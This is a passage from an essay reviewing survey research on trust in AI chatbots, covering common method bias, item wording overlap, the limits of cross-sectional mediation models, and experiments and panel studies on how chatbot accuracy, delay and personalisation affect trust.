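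Use can rise without much trust, partly because many uses carry little risk. In Pew's survey, 25% of adults used chatbots for fun and 24% to create or edit images or videos, where a mistake is usually obvious or harmless. Searching for information was the most common use, at 42%, and users can check many of the results. Medical advice is more serious, and the 20% of adults who had used chatbots for it may have trusted the advice, but they may also have checked it with a doctor before acting on it.

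Among employed adults, 38% used chatbots for tasks at work, and some of them may have done so because their employers expected it. Davis's model assumes that use is voluntary. People who have to use a chatbot can do so every day without finding it useful or trusting it, so rising use at work is weak evidence that people find chatbots useful or trust them.

Age differences are another reason not to treat use as a sign of approval. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. These percentages don't show whether the young people who expect harm are also the ones who use chatbots most. But a researcher who surveyed only students about their own chatbots could easily find that they consider them useful, easy to use and fairly trustworthy, without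 learning that their age group is the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society.

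## Could the wording of the questionnaire produce the links?

In most of these surveys, the same person rates a chatbot's usefulness and their trust in it on the same form. The two ratings can then rise and fall together even when the opinions behind them are unrelated, because a good mood or a habit of agreeing affects every answer the person gives in one sitting. Some items meant to measure trust are also very close in meaning to items meant to measure usefulness, which can have the same effect.

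### One person, one sitting

Researchers use the term common method bias for the effect of answering all the questions in one sitting and in the same style. Suppose two students have the same opinion of a chatbot, but one marks 4 for any reasonable statement and the other marks 3 unless she feels strongly. The first student will score higher on usefulness, ease of use, trust and intention. Mood can have the same effect, and so can a wish to seem consistent, since someone who has just called a chatbot useful may feel odd saying he doesn't trust it.

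In an invented example, a questionnaire has four items for each of five constructs, and people's real opinions on the five are unrelated. Their general tendency to agree accounts for 30% of the variation in every answer, their real opinion for 40%, and chance for the remaining 30%. Two items from the same construct then correlate at 0.70, and two items from different constructs at 0.30. Each scale has an excellent alpha of 0.90, and any two scale scores correlate at about 0.39 even though the opinions they measure are unrelated.

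Fitting the simplest mediation model to the example's scores for trust, usefulness and intention would give an indirect effect of about 0.11, which would be statistically significant with 200 respondents. This is about as large as the real estimate for online shoppers, 0.10, even though no opinion in the example affects any other.

Real answers may be less distorted than this. Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, note that Malhotra, Kim and Patil reanalysed the online shoppers' answers in 2006 and concluded that some common method bias was inevitable but didn't change which model the data supported.

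The order of the items could also bias the results. Davis's questionnaire grouped the usefulness items together and the ease items together, which might encourage people to repeat an answer down the page. That would make each scale look more reliable, and the two scales more distinct, than they are. In *A critical assessment of potential measurement biases in the technology acceptance model*, Davis and Venkatesh (1996) compared questionnaires with grouped and mixed items in three experiments and found no significant difference.

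This is good evidence for the scales, because it means their reliability doesn't depend on a convenient layout. It doesn't rule out other kinds of bias, since people who got the mixed version still answered the same items in one sitting, in the same mood and with the same habits.

### Questions that fit either scale

An item such as "this chatbot gives reliable help" could belong to a trust scale because of "reliable" or to a usefulness scale because of "help". Published scales contain similar cases. In this table, the trust items come from the 2003 survey of online shoppers by Gefen, Karahanna and Straub, and the usefulness items from Davis's questionnaire about the graphics program Chartmaster:

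| Trust in an online shop | Usefulness of a program |
|---|---|
| "I know it provides good service" | "I would find CHART-MASTER useful in my job" |
| "I know it is honest" | "Using CHART-MASTER in my job would increase my productivity" |

The overlap mattered little among the shoppers, because they rated the shop's service but the website's usefulness. Rewording both scales for a chatbot makes it a problem, because the service a chatbot provides is its help with the task. Someone who thinks it provides good service can hardly call it useless, so the items in the top row would correlate regardless of how much people trusted the chatbot. The items in the bottom row would remain distinct, because a chatbot could raise a person's productivity and still mislead her about what it does with her data.

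Pitts and Motamedi's trust items are closer to the top row, which may partly explain the HTMT ratio of 0.904 between trust and usefulness.

### TAM from newspaper articles

Gefen and Larsen tested how much of TAM they could recover from the words in its questionnaire, with no respondents at all. They used latent semantic analysis, which treats words as related if they tend to appear in similar texts. The method has four steps:

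1. They took two large collections of articles from 1998 to 2007. The business collection had 84,836 articles (about 46 million words) from sources such as *The Wall Street Journal* and *Forbes*. The news collection had 162,929 articles (about 107 million words) from nine newspapers. Every article mentioned the chief executive of at least one large American company, and none was chosen for its relevance to TAM.
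2. Software counted how often each word appeared in each article, gave common words less weight, and compressed the counts into 500 numbers per word. These numbers work like coordinates. Words that appear in similar articles get similar coordinates, even if they never appear together.
3. The software added up the coordinates of the words in each of Davis's items, which gave every item its own position in this "semantic space".
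4. Gefen and Larsen correlated the items' coordinates and analysed the correlations as if they came from 500 respondents.

The items fell into the three expected groups, usefulness, ease of use and intention, once Gefen and Larsen had removed four that didn't fit neatly. They then estimated the paths. The table gives these in standard deviations, calculated from the published correlations, with the published coefficients in brackets:

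| Path between Davis's constructs | Business articles | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use to usefulness | 0.72 (0.97) | 0.59 (0.81) |
| Usefulness to intention | 0.67 (0.81) | 0.66 (0.73) |
| Ease of use to intention | 0.07 (0.12) | 0.10 (0.15) |

As with Davis's real users, ease works mainly through usefulness.

The software evidently sorted the items partly by repeated phrases. The three intention items are a single sentence with different answer scales, so they were bound to form a group. That sentence and all six usefulness items contain the word "job", but none of the ease items do. The four items that Gefen and Larsen removed, one for usefulness and three for ease, are the only four that contain "I would find".

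### What the real answers added

Gefen and Larsen repeated the analysis with the items from the 2003 shopping survey, for which they also had the correlations between real people's answers. These coefficients are not in standard deviations, so the explained variation is the safer comparison:

| | Shoppers' answers | Business articles | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use to usefulness | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
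| Usefulness to intention | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Ease of use to intention | 0.31 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Variation in usefulness explained | 48% | 34% | 30% |
| Variation in intention explained | 67% | 2% | 0% |

The articles reproduced much of the link between ease and usefulness but almost none of the links with intention. The wording may again explain this, because every item for ease and usefulness mentions "the website", while the intention items mention "the online vendor" and share little vocabulary with the others. Yet the shoppers' answers about intention were still strongly related to their answers about ease and usefulness. Shared wording can't explain that, although answering all the questions in one sitting could.

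Gefen and Larsen also ran a formal test, which they propose as a control for word closeness. They took the model of the shoppers' answers and fixed its item loadings at the values from the articles. If the answers reflected only word closeness, the model should have fitted about as well as before. Instead, with the loadings from the news articles, the chi-square, a measure of misfit, rose from 62.82 to 138.32, a highly significant increase for seven fixed loadings. They conclude that real survey data give a significantly better model and that TAM is not based solely on word closeness.

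They report the same result for the business articles, but the published figures are inconsistent. A rise from 62.82 to 71.11 is 8.29, not the 67.21 in the article, and 8.29 is not significant. The smaller figure is probably right, since the loadings from the business articles were already close to those from the survey.

TAM therefore held up clearly under the control in one collection and doubtfully in the other. The control also fixes the loadings but leaves the paths between constructs free, so it can't show how strong the path from ease to usefulness would be without the shared wording. The difference in explained intention, 67% against 2% or less, is more convincing evidence that the shoppers' answers reflected more than the wording.

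Word closeness isn't necessarily an error, either. Gefen and Larsen present their result as praise for how carefully Davis built his scales, and they suggest that the link between ease and usefulness may be familiar enough to appear in ordinary journalism. Reporters may write about easy tools and fast work together because easy tools do save time. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) similarly cautions that two items can be close in meaning because they share wording or because they concern the same thing.

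### Trust, distrust and workplace surveys

The same approach has been less informative about trust. In *Trust and Distrust as Artifacts of Language*, Gefen, Fresneda and Larsen (2020) placed the shoppers' items for trust, familiarity and intention, along with three new items for distrust, in a semantic space built from 13,902 paragraphs of psychology textbooks. The coefficient from trust to intention was 0.52, again with no respondents. The items for trust and distrust also formed separate groups, which has been hard to show in surveys of real people.

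All seven trust items open with the same long phrase about the customer's past experience with the vendor. Their similarities to one another ranged from 0.96 to 1.00, where 1.00 is a perfect match, and the researchers had to drop three items. The method also doesn't distinguish agreement from disagreement. The intention to use a credit card had a similarity of 0.83 with both "I know it is honest" and "I distrust the vendor", although a person who agreed with one of these statements would usually reject the other. The textbooks therefore show that trust and buying are related topics, but not that people buy from shops they trust.

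Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, applied text analysis to surveys that people had filled in. They started from the idea that one answer can determine another. We can't predict whether someone will agree that "Today is Monday", but anyone who does will also agree that "Tomorrow is Tuesday". The two answers would correlate perfectly, but the correlation would show only that respondents understand the days of the week.

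They used the same business and news articles as Gefen and Larsen, plus press releases and a database of word meanings. In three Norwegian workplace surveys, the similarity of the items explained 79%, 53% and 47% of the variation in the correlations between items. These percentages measure how well wording predicts which items go together, not how a particular employee will answer. (The article also gives figures of 68% to 87%, but for these the researchers told the software which scale each item belonged to, which makes the prediction much easier.)

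In one of the three surveys, employees with inspiring managers reported more effort and better work, and their interest in the job appeared to mediate the link. Arnulf and colleagues found that the similarities between the items fitted the same pattern. The wording of a questionnaire can therefore largely predict a mediation result before anyone fills it in.

Wording explained only 0.4% of the variation in 5,332 business students' answers to a personality test. The result suggested that questionnaires could avoid links caused by wording if their items described varied behaviour rather than repeating one idea.

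### Language models as respondents

Results from newer language models make that exception seem less certain. Ravenda, Preti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs*, compared the similarity of items with the correlations between people's answers. The two correlated at 0.77 for a questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress, and at 0.67 to 0.69 for a personality test when the best models were used. The Norwegian study used a different test, and the personality figures are averages of separate results for the five traits, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But some of the earlier failure may have come from weaker software.

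Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales*, trained a language model to predict correlations and tested it on new items. Its predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.59 for pairs of items and 0.84 for pairs of scales. The result for scales matters more here because path coefficients in TAM studies come from correlations between scales.

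The closest test to the chatbot surveys used a questionnaire about self-driving cars that measured trust, performance expectancy and intention, among other things. In *Revealing the influence of semantic similarity on survey responses*, Lehtonen, Buder-Gröndahl and Nordhoff (2025) simulated respondents whose answers depended on how similar the items were in meaning, plus random noise. The simulated answers reproduced the groups of items found in real people's answers and accounted for 40% of the pattern of correlations. The researchers could also identify links between constructs that similar wording might have inflated.

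In a follow-up, *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) gave three language models some of a person's answers and had them predict the rest. They compared the models with simple programs that only matched similar sentences. The models always did better for the survey on self-driving cars. For a less familiar survey on light electric vehicles, the models did no better when given only a fifth of the answers. The invented answers in 2025 had reproduced the expected groups of items, but the simple programs' answers did not do so in either survey, so the 2025 result may depend on the details of the method.

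These studies make it likely that wording contributes a substantial part of the correlation between trust and usefulness in chatbot surveys, but they don't measure how much. The 40% figure is for a whole questionnaire about cars, and the share for one pair of constructs could be much higher or lower. A direct test would need only the items and the published correlations.

### Harman's test and variance inflation

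Survey researchers often use Harman's single-factor test as a quick check for common method bias. They run one factor analysis on all the items to find a few underlying dimensions, then see how much of the variation the largest one explains. If it explains less than 50%, they usually report that bias is not a serious concern.

The invented questionnaire with five unrelated opinions would pass, because its largest factor would explain about 40% of the variation. Every link between constructs in that example is false, so a pass is very weak evidence.

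A failed test is also hard to interpret. *AI-Automation Tooling in Computer Engineering Education* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 103 students in Thailand straight after workshops on building AI automations. The questionnaire had two items for each of six constructs, including usefulness, ease of use and intention. One factor explained 73.1% of the variation in answers, and a stricter analysis also found only one factor. Pyae suggests that the students may really have had a single overall opinion of the tool, or that answering all the items in one sitting may have made their answers more alike. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, so Pyae advises treating the correlations between constructs as upper limits.

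Other researchers check for this with the variance inflation factor, often with a limit of 3.3. That limit is lenient, because a construct passes as long as the other constructs explain less than about 70% of its variation. The invented questionnaire would pass, with a value of only 1.4. Usefulness in Pitts and Motamedi's survey would fail, with a value of 5.2, but that could be because the students' beliefs really are closely related. Neither check should change anyone's opinion of a study much.

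### Better ways to separate the answers

Changing how researchers collect the data is more effective than testing for bias afterwards. One option is to measure trust and usefulness at separate times, perhaps two weeks apart. A good mood on the first day then can't affect both sets of answers, and people are less likely to remember what they said and try to match it. But a person who tends to agree with everything will probably still do so two weeks later, and the delay doesn't fix questions that overlap in content. Some people will also have changed their minds in between, which lowers the correlation even if there was no bias to remove.

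A marker variable deals better with lasting habits. Researchers add a few items on something that should have no connection with the topic, such as how much people like the colour blue, with the same answer scale. If these items correlate with trust, the correlation presumably comes from how people fill in forms. A simple correction is

corrected r = (r − m) / (1 − m)

where *r* is the correlation between two constructs and *m* is the correlation with the marker. If trust and usefulness correlate at 0.50 and the marker correlates with them at 0.20, the corrected figure is about 0.38. In the invented questionnaire, a marker scale would correlate with everything at 0.39, and the correction would rightly reduce every link to zero.

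The marker only removes bias that it shares with the other items. A person who is excited about AI may rate every statement about chatbots highly but have no particular feelings about blue, so the marker would not remove that bias. The marker also doesn't help with items that overlap in wording, because it shares none of that wording.

Usage logs would be a clear improvement on the surveys that ask people how often they use ChatGPT. A bank, for example, can record how often a customer opens its chatbot without relying on her memory or mood. But logs help only with the link between beliefs and use. Trust and perceived usefulness would still both be measured by the questionnaire, so the link between them would be as doubtful as before.

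For that link, the most direct remedy is to rewrite the items. The usefulness items could cover time saved or work completed, and the trust items could cover honesty, privacy and whether the person would act on an answer without checking it. Software can help find the worst overlaps before the survey starts. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) describes a model that Wulff and Mata trained on 200,000 pairs of items and used to detect scales that duplicate each other.

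Believing that a chatbot is competent is part of trusting it, and competence also makes it useful. Removing the competence items from a trust scale would therefore reduce its overlap with usefulness, but it would also leave out much of what people mean when they say they trust a chatbot. Researchers could instead measure competence on its own scale and report its link with usefulness separately from those of honesty and privacy. If only competence were strongly linked with usefulness, it would then be easy to see that the link was partly a matter of definition.

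## Do the surveys show what causes trust?

A cross-sectional survey, however well worded, cannot show whether perceived usefulness leads to trust or trust leads to perceived usefulness. It measures everything once, and the correlations would look the same either way, so researchers choose the direction from theory. Experiments and studies that follow the same people over time can test that choice. Recent ones support an effect of a chatbot's performance on trust, provided users find out how well it performed, but they do not yet establish that perceived usefulness or ease of use mediates the effect.

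### The same correlations with the arrows reversed

Among the students surveyed by Pitts and Motamedi, ease of use and usefulness correlated at 0.746, usefulness and trust at 0.827, and ease of use and trust at 0.628. These three correlations are enough to calculate the simplest mediation model with the variables in any order. The comparison below is based on these published figures but does not appear in their article.

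Suppose first that ease makes a chatbot seem useful and usefulness leads to trust. Ease is the starting point X, usefulness the mediator M, and trust the outcome Y. With scores in standard deviations, the path from X to M is simply their correlation, 0.746. The path from M to Y is

b = (r_MY − r_XY·r_XM) / (1 − r_XM²)

The top line removes the part of the link between usefulness and trust that both owe to ease. The bottom line is the share of the variation in usefulness that ease doesn't account for. With the students' figures,

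b = (0.827 − 0.628 × 0.746) / (1 − 0.746²) = 0.3585 / 0.4435 = 0.808

The indirect effect is 0.746 × 0.808 = 0.603. The total effect is the correlation between ease and trust, 0.628, which leaves 0.025 for the direct effect.

Now reverse both arrows, so that trust makes a chatbot seem useful and usefulness makes it seem easy. The first path is 0.827, and the second is

b = (0.746 − 0.628 × 0.827) / (1 − 0.827²) = 0.2266 / 0.3161 = 0.717

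When trust is modeled as the cause of ease, the indirect effect through usefulness is 0.827 × 0.717 = 0.593, and the direct effect is 0.035. Researchers could therefore use the same answers to report either that usefulness carries 94% of the effect of trust on ease or that it carries 96% of the effect of ease on trust.

Neither model fits better than the other. Each has three paths to match three correlations, so it reproduces them perfectly. In the first model, for example, 0.808 + 0.025 × 0.746 gives back the correlation of 0.827 between usefulness and trust. A larger survey would make the figures more precise but would not help anyone choose between the models. Other orders fit perfectly too:

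| Order | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ease → usefulness → trust | 0.603 | 0.025 |
| Trust → usefulness → ease | 0.593 | 0.035 |
| Ease → trust → usefulness | 0.372 | 0.374 |
| Trust → ease → usefulness | 0.235 | 0.592 |

Gefen, Karahanna and Straub used the third order for online shoppers. The fourth is the order in Pitts and Motamedi's own model, leaving out the model's other constructs.

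Models with more constructs usually leave out some arrows. A fit test can then reject a model that lacks a needed arrow, but it often can't detect an arrow that points the wrong way. Pitts and Motamedi report a standardized root mean square residual of 0.070, which measures the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies. This figure is for a "saturated" version of the model, which links every construct to every other, so reversing an arrow would leave it essentially unchanged.

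### Common causes and feedback

The three beliefs might not affect each other. A student who is enthusiastic about AI may rate chatbots as easy, useful and trustworthy for that reason alone. The students' correlations also fit this explanation. If enthusiasm correlated at 0.753 with ease, 0.991 with usefulness and 0.834 with trust, multiplying these figures in pairs would give the three observed correlations.

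The figure of 0.991 is hard to believe. A score based on four answers always contains some random error, so nothing outside the questionnaire could predict it almost perfectly. Enthusiasm is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could easily be part of it, as could the habit of agreeing with every statement.

The survey didn't measure enthusiasm, but it did measure enjoyment, which is fairly close. Enjoyment correlated with usefulness at 0.758, trust at 0.716 and ease at 0.623. The survey also can't show whether enjoyment is a common cause of all three or a result of usefulness. If it is a common cause, the model should hold it fixed, and the indirect effect of ease on trust through usefulness then falls from 0.60 to 0.30. If students enjoy chatbots because they find them useful, holding enjoyment fixed removes part of a real effect and 0.30 is too low.

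Usefulness and trust may also each raise the other. The correlation of 0.827 between them could come from an effect of 0.827 in either direction alone, or from effects of about 0.53 in both directions at once if the other influences on the two beliefs are unrelated and equally strong. A single correlation is not enough to tell these cases apart.

### Measuring a slow process once

Even if theory is right about the direction and there is no common cause, a single survey can still give the wrong answer, because mediation takes time. Ease of use this month might affect how useful a chatbot seems next month, and that might affect trust the month after, but the survey measures all three on the same day.

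Maxwell and Cole (2007), in *Bias in Cross-Sectional Analyses of Longitudinal Mediation*, worked out how large the error can be. In their invented example, parents' depression leads to depression in the child only through problematic parenting, so parenting mediates 100% of the effect. A survey of 100 such families at one point in time gave a direct effect of 0.22 and an indirect effect of 0.05, so parenting appeared to mediate only 19%.

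The error arose because the parents' depression was more stable than their parenting. Depression scores correlated at 0.90 from one occasion to the next, while parenting scores correlated at only 0.41. Current depression was therefore a good indicator of past depression, which had already affected the child, but current parenting was a poor indicator of past parenting. As a result, the regression counted effects that had passed through parenting as direct effects of depression.

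Maxwell and Cole show that when mediation is complete, a single survey gives the correct direct effect of zero only if the starting point and the mediator are equally stable. If the starting point is more stable, the estimated direct effect is too high (0.27 in one of their cases, with stabilities of 0.9 and 0.5). If the mediator is more stable, the estimate is negative (−0.17 in another case, with stabilities of 0.7 and 0.9). Even with equal stabilities, the estimated indirect effect is usually wrong. A single survey can also produce a substantial indirect effect when the true one over time is zero.

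For chatbots, the direction of the error is unknown. People's ratings of ease may settle quickly once they know how to use a chatbot, while their ratings of usefulness change with their tasks. Surveys would then understate how much of the effect of ease passes through usefulness. If usefulness ratings are steadier, surveys would instead understate the direct effect of ease. A large sample doesn't correct the error, because the survey is estimating the wrong quantity.

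The problem extends beyond research on technology. Maxwell and Cole reviewed 72 mediation studies published in five leading psychology journals in 2005, and 53% were essentially cross-sectional. Only seven measured the cause, the mediator and the outcome in that order, and only one of those also controlled for people's earlier scores on both the mediator and the outcome.

### The defence from theory and prediction

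Researchers who fit these models can reasonably reply that theory is supposed to set the direction of each effect and the survey only estimates its size. This works quite well for the effect of perceived ease of use on perceived usefulness, because Davis gave a reason for that direction and a reason against the reverse.

Theories conflict over whether trust or ease of use comes first. Pitts and Motamedi put trust first because it saves users from checking answers, while Gefen and colleagues put ease first because customers judge a shop by its website. Both explanations are plausible, and both may be true. A model that puts trust first is correct only if trust affects ease and ease doesn't affect trust, and an argument for the first claim doesn't establish the second.

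Pitts and Motamedi also cite research by Carolin Ebermann and colleagues in which people's expectations before using an AI system predicted whether they accepted it afterwards. The system's measured performance mainly affected their experience of using it. This partly supports putting general attitudes early in the causal chain, but those attitudes could also be a common cause of everything after them.

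The other defence is that prediction doesn't require knowing causes. A university that wants to know which students will use a chatbot next term can ask them how useful, enjoyable and trustworthy they find it. In Pitts and Motamedi's survey, the five predictors together account for most of the variation in intention, regardless of what causes what. But a university that redesigns its chatbot to raise trust needs to know what the redesign will change, and it can't learn that from a good prediction. Pitts and Motamedi mostly write of associations and call their data a snapshot, although they hypothesise that one belief "positively influences" another.

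### Why randomising a feature is not enough

An experiment solves part of the problem. If a bank gives a randomly chosen half of its customers an easier chatbot, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including their enthusiasm for AI. Any difference in trust or perceived ease beyond chance is then an effect of the easier chatbot.

The bank has still not randomised perceived ease. Customers given the same version will rate its ease differently, and those who find it easier may also be the ones who like and trust technology. The link between ease and trust is therefore a correlation, with the same problems as one from a survey. The new version might also raise trust by looking more professional, and the calculation could wrongly include that increase in the effect of ease.

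Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, welcome experiments on mediation but warn that even these leave some threats in place. *Learning about Causal Mechanisms* (2011) makes the stronger claim that even randomising both the feature and the mediator can't identify a mechanism. One reason is that people differ. Suppose the new version makes the chatbot one point easier to use for half of the customers, whose trust doesn't depend on ease. The other half find it no easier, but their trust would rise by one point for each extra point of ease. Each path averages 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives an indirect effect of 0.25, even though the new version didn't change anyone's trust by making the chatbot easier to use.

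Imai, Jo and Stuart (2011), in *Using Potential Outcomes to Understand Causal Mediation Analysis*, explain the necessary assumptions by comparing what would happen to the same person under different conditions. For a customer using the new chatbot, the indirect effect is her actual trust minus the trust she would have if she found it only as easy to use as the old one. Nobody can observe that hypothetical level of trust, so researchers have to estimate it from other customers.

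That estimate is sound only if nothing unmeasured affects both perceived ease and trust. It also fails if the new version changes something else that affects both, such as how much people use the chatbot. People may use an easier chatbot more, and practice may make it seem easier still and give them more reason to trust it. If researchers ignore amount of use, they leave in a common cause of perceived ease and trust, but if they hold it fixed, they remove part of the new version's effect. In a survey, where researchers haven't randomised anything, the first variable in the chain must also share no unmeasured causes with the mediator or the outcome.

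### How a sensitivity analysis works

Researchers can't test these assumptions directly, but they can calculate how wrong an assumption would have to be before the conclusion changed. *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search* outlines one such method. The usual calculation assumes that the unexplained parts of the two mediation equations are uncorrelated. A hidden common cause, such as enthusiasm, would make them correlate. The researcher recalculates the indirect effect using different assumed values for that correlation.

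For the students' figures, in the order ease → usefulness → trust, the results are:

| Assumed hidden correlation | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual assumption) | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

A hidden correlation of about 0.43 would halve the indirect effect, and one of 0.69 would eliminate it. A correlation of 0.69 is strong, so the indirect effect isn't fragile in this sense. But enthusiasm, similar wording and answering style could all contribute to the hidden correlation, and its size cannot be determined from the survey. The calculation also assumes that the model has the direction of causation right. The same calculation on a reversed model would give equally plausible numbers.

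### Changing the quality of the answers

The most informative recent experiments varied how often a chatbot was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then had them discuss five of the questions with an advisor. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some people, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the person's original answer. The researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

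In the first experiment, with 123 students, people learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, with 128, they didn't. The third, with 420, assigned feedback at random. Its last question was also harder to win, because the model had to talk each person out of a correct answer they were sure about. The figures are for conversations with the model:

| Experiment | Feedback on earlier answers | Switched, if the AI had always been right | Switched, if it had always been wrong |
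|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

Neither of the differences without feedback was significant. The students' ratings followed a similar pattern. Jones and colleagues asked how likely people would be to follow the advisor's advice in a real situation, which is close to measuring trust as willingness to depend. With feedback, the advisor that had been right averaged 4.1 out of 7 and the one that had been wrong averaged 2.5. Without feedback, the averages were 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

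Because the researchers set the advisor's accuracy, trust can't have caused it. This is much better evidence that a chatbot's performance affects trust than a survey provides. For performance to have this effect, people have to find out whether the answers were right, a condition missing from the surveys. Without feedback, people in the third experiment resisted false arguments more than true ones in the early conversations, but their doubts about one answer didn't make them rely less on the next.

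Jones and colleagues didn't measure perceived usefulness, so the experiments test whether performance affects trust, but not whether perceived usefulness explains the effect. People might trust an accurate chatbot because it has been useful to them, or simply because its answers have been right.

A fourth experiment, with feedback and the newer GPT-5, suggests that trust may start high and mainly fall. When the model disagreed with people in the first conversation, it persuaded them 83% of the time. After it had been right four times in a row, it persuaded them 90% of the time, which was not a significant rise, although a comparison that accounted for how often the model was arguing for the truth did find a rise, from 74% to 90%. After it had been right twice and wrong twice, the figure was 55%. If errors lower trust more than successes raise it, a single path coefficient for usefulness would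 not show the difference.

### Changing speed and style

Waiting time is one of the easiest features to vary. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 American adults use GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began. Participants rated the answers slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, at 6.44 against 6.19 on a seven-point scale. About 31% of those who noticed a delay and commented on it thought the AI was thinking or processing.

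Trust in the information didn't differ significantly between the delays or between the tasks, although people rated the answers more useful for writing (6.52) than for advice (6.18). But the experiment was too small to show whether usefulness affects trust. If trust rose by 0.6 standard deviations for each standard deviation of usefulness, as in Choudhury and Shamszare's survey of ChatGPT users, the 9-second delay would have raised trust by about 0.17 standard deviations. With 80 people in each group, an experiment would detect a difference that small about one time in five. The chance of detecting the expected difference between tasks would be about half.

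The experiment also measured usefulness and trust with only one item each. Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people whose actual delays ran more than 20% over the intended ones, which may have left the groups less alike than random assignment made them. The closest measure of ease of use was a set of workload questions, and the delay had no significant effect on any of them. The experiment therefore can't show what happens to trust when a chatbot becomes easier to use.

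A larger experiment from Google DeepMind varied personalisation. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had a profile from an earlier questionnaire, another had summaries of previous conversations, and the third had neither. After the first session, people with either personalised version were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.34 to 0.39 points, though they rated its competence about the same as the others did. (The version with summaries had nothing to remember yet, so the researchers suggest that its instructions on how to personalise made the difference.)

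Willingness to act on a chatbot's advice is one form of trust, so this is a sign that a feature can change trust without first changing how capable the chatbot seems. But the questionnaire had no general trust scale, and the gap narrowed over the week.

### Following users over time

In the same five-day study, perceived usefulness and perceived competence each rose by 0.14 points per session in all three groups. Familiarity may therefore make a chatbot seem more useful even if its features stay the same. Akbulut and colleagues had no group that skipped the conversations, so they can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of answering the same questions every day.

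Usefulness moved the other way in an office. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, surveyed 124 employees of North Carolina's transport department before and after eight weeks with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Most had barely used it before. The averages are out of 5:

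| Construct | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 3.85 | 3.62 | −0.23 |
| Perceived ease of use | 3.60 | 3.69 | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Trust | 3.20 | 3.24 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Intention | 3.80 | 3.88 | +0.08 (not significant) |

If trust changed by half a point for each one-point change in usefulness, as Jiang and colleagues' survey of Chinese students would suggest, the employees' trust should have fallen by about 0.12, but it didn't fall. However, the employees also had weeks of training, which could have raised trust while the drop in usefulness lowered it, and there was no comparison group. The two usefulness scores also measured different things, because employees first rated what Copilot would do and later rated what it had done.

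Individuals' scores changed more than the averages did. Shoghli and colleagues sorted the staff into three groups by their scores on the four constructs. Of the 19 most positive, 68% had moved to a less positive group by the end, while 40% of the 35 most sceptical had moved up to the middle group. Usefulness and trust scores both tended to rise in people who moved up and fall in those who moved down.

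This seems to support a link between the two beliefs, but the method would probably produce this result even without one. The groups are defined by usefulness, trust and other measures, so someone can hardly move up a group without gaining on some of them. People with extreme scores also tend to score closer to the average the second time, because extreme scores are partly luck. Correlating each person's change in usefulness ratings with their change in trust would be more informative, though it still wouldn't show which changed first.

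Other panel studies show that the beliefs change with experience, but not what drives the changes. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49% of students trusted GitHub Copilot more after first using it and 17% trusted it less. After extended use, 39% reported a rise and 37% a fall. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the average rating of AI's reliability went from 4.1 to 5.0 and then 4.9 over three waves. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) found that scientific staff came to find Microsoft 365 Copilot easier to use, but administrative staff did not.

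To find out which belief tends to come first, researchers can use a cross-lagged panel model, which Akbulut and colleagues recommend for future work on how users' perceptions and behaviour affect each other. It needs both beliefs at two or more times. For trust and usefulness, the equations are

Trust₂ = b₁ × trust₁ + b₂ × usefulness₁ + e

Usefulness₂ = d₁ × usefulness₁ + d₂ × trust₁ + e

The coefficient b₂ shows whether people who found the chatbot more useful at the start later trusted it more than their earlier trust would predict. The coefficient d₂ shows whether people who trusted it more at the start later found it more useful than their earlier ratings of usefulness would predict. If only b₂ is clearly above zero, perceived usefulness probably leads to trust rather than the reverse. If both are, the two beliefs may reinforce each other. Shoghli and colleagues have the scores to estimate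 both equations, although with 124 people the estimates would have wide margins of error. The two-wave survey in Jordan measured beliefs first and use later, so it can help test whether intention leads to actual use, but not whether usefulness leads to trust or the reverse.

A cross-lagged model can still give misleading results, because lasting enthusiasm for AI could make both b₂ and d₂ positive even if neither belief affects the other. Researchers need at least three waves to separate such stable differences between people from changes within each person. Three waves also allow a proper test of mediation, with ease measured at the first, usefulness at the second and trust at the third. The interval between waves matters too (Selig, Preacher and Little, 2012). People can learn in an afternoon how easy a chatbot is to use, but may need months to discover that some of its answers were wrong,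 so a survey every eight weeks could miss one effect entirely and measure the other before it is complete.

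## Does a model made for office software fit AI chatbots?

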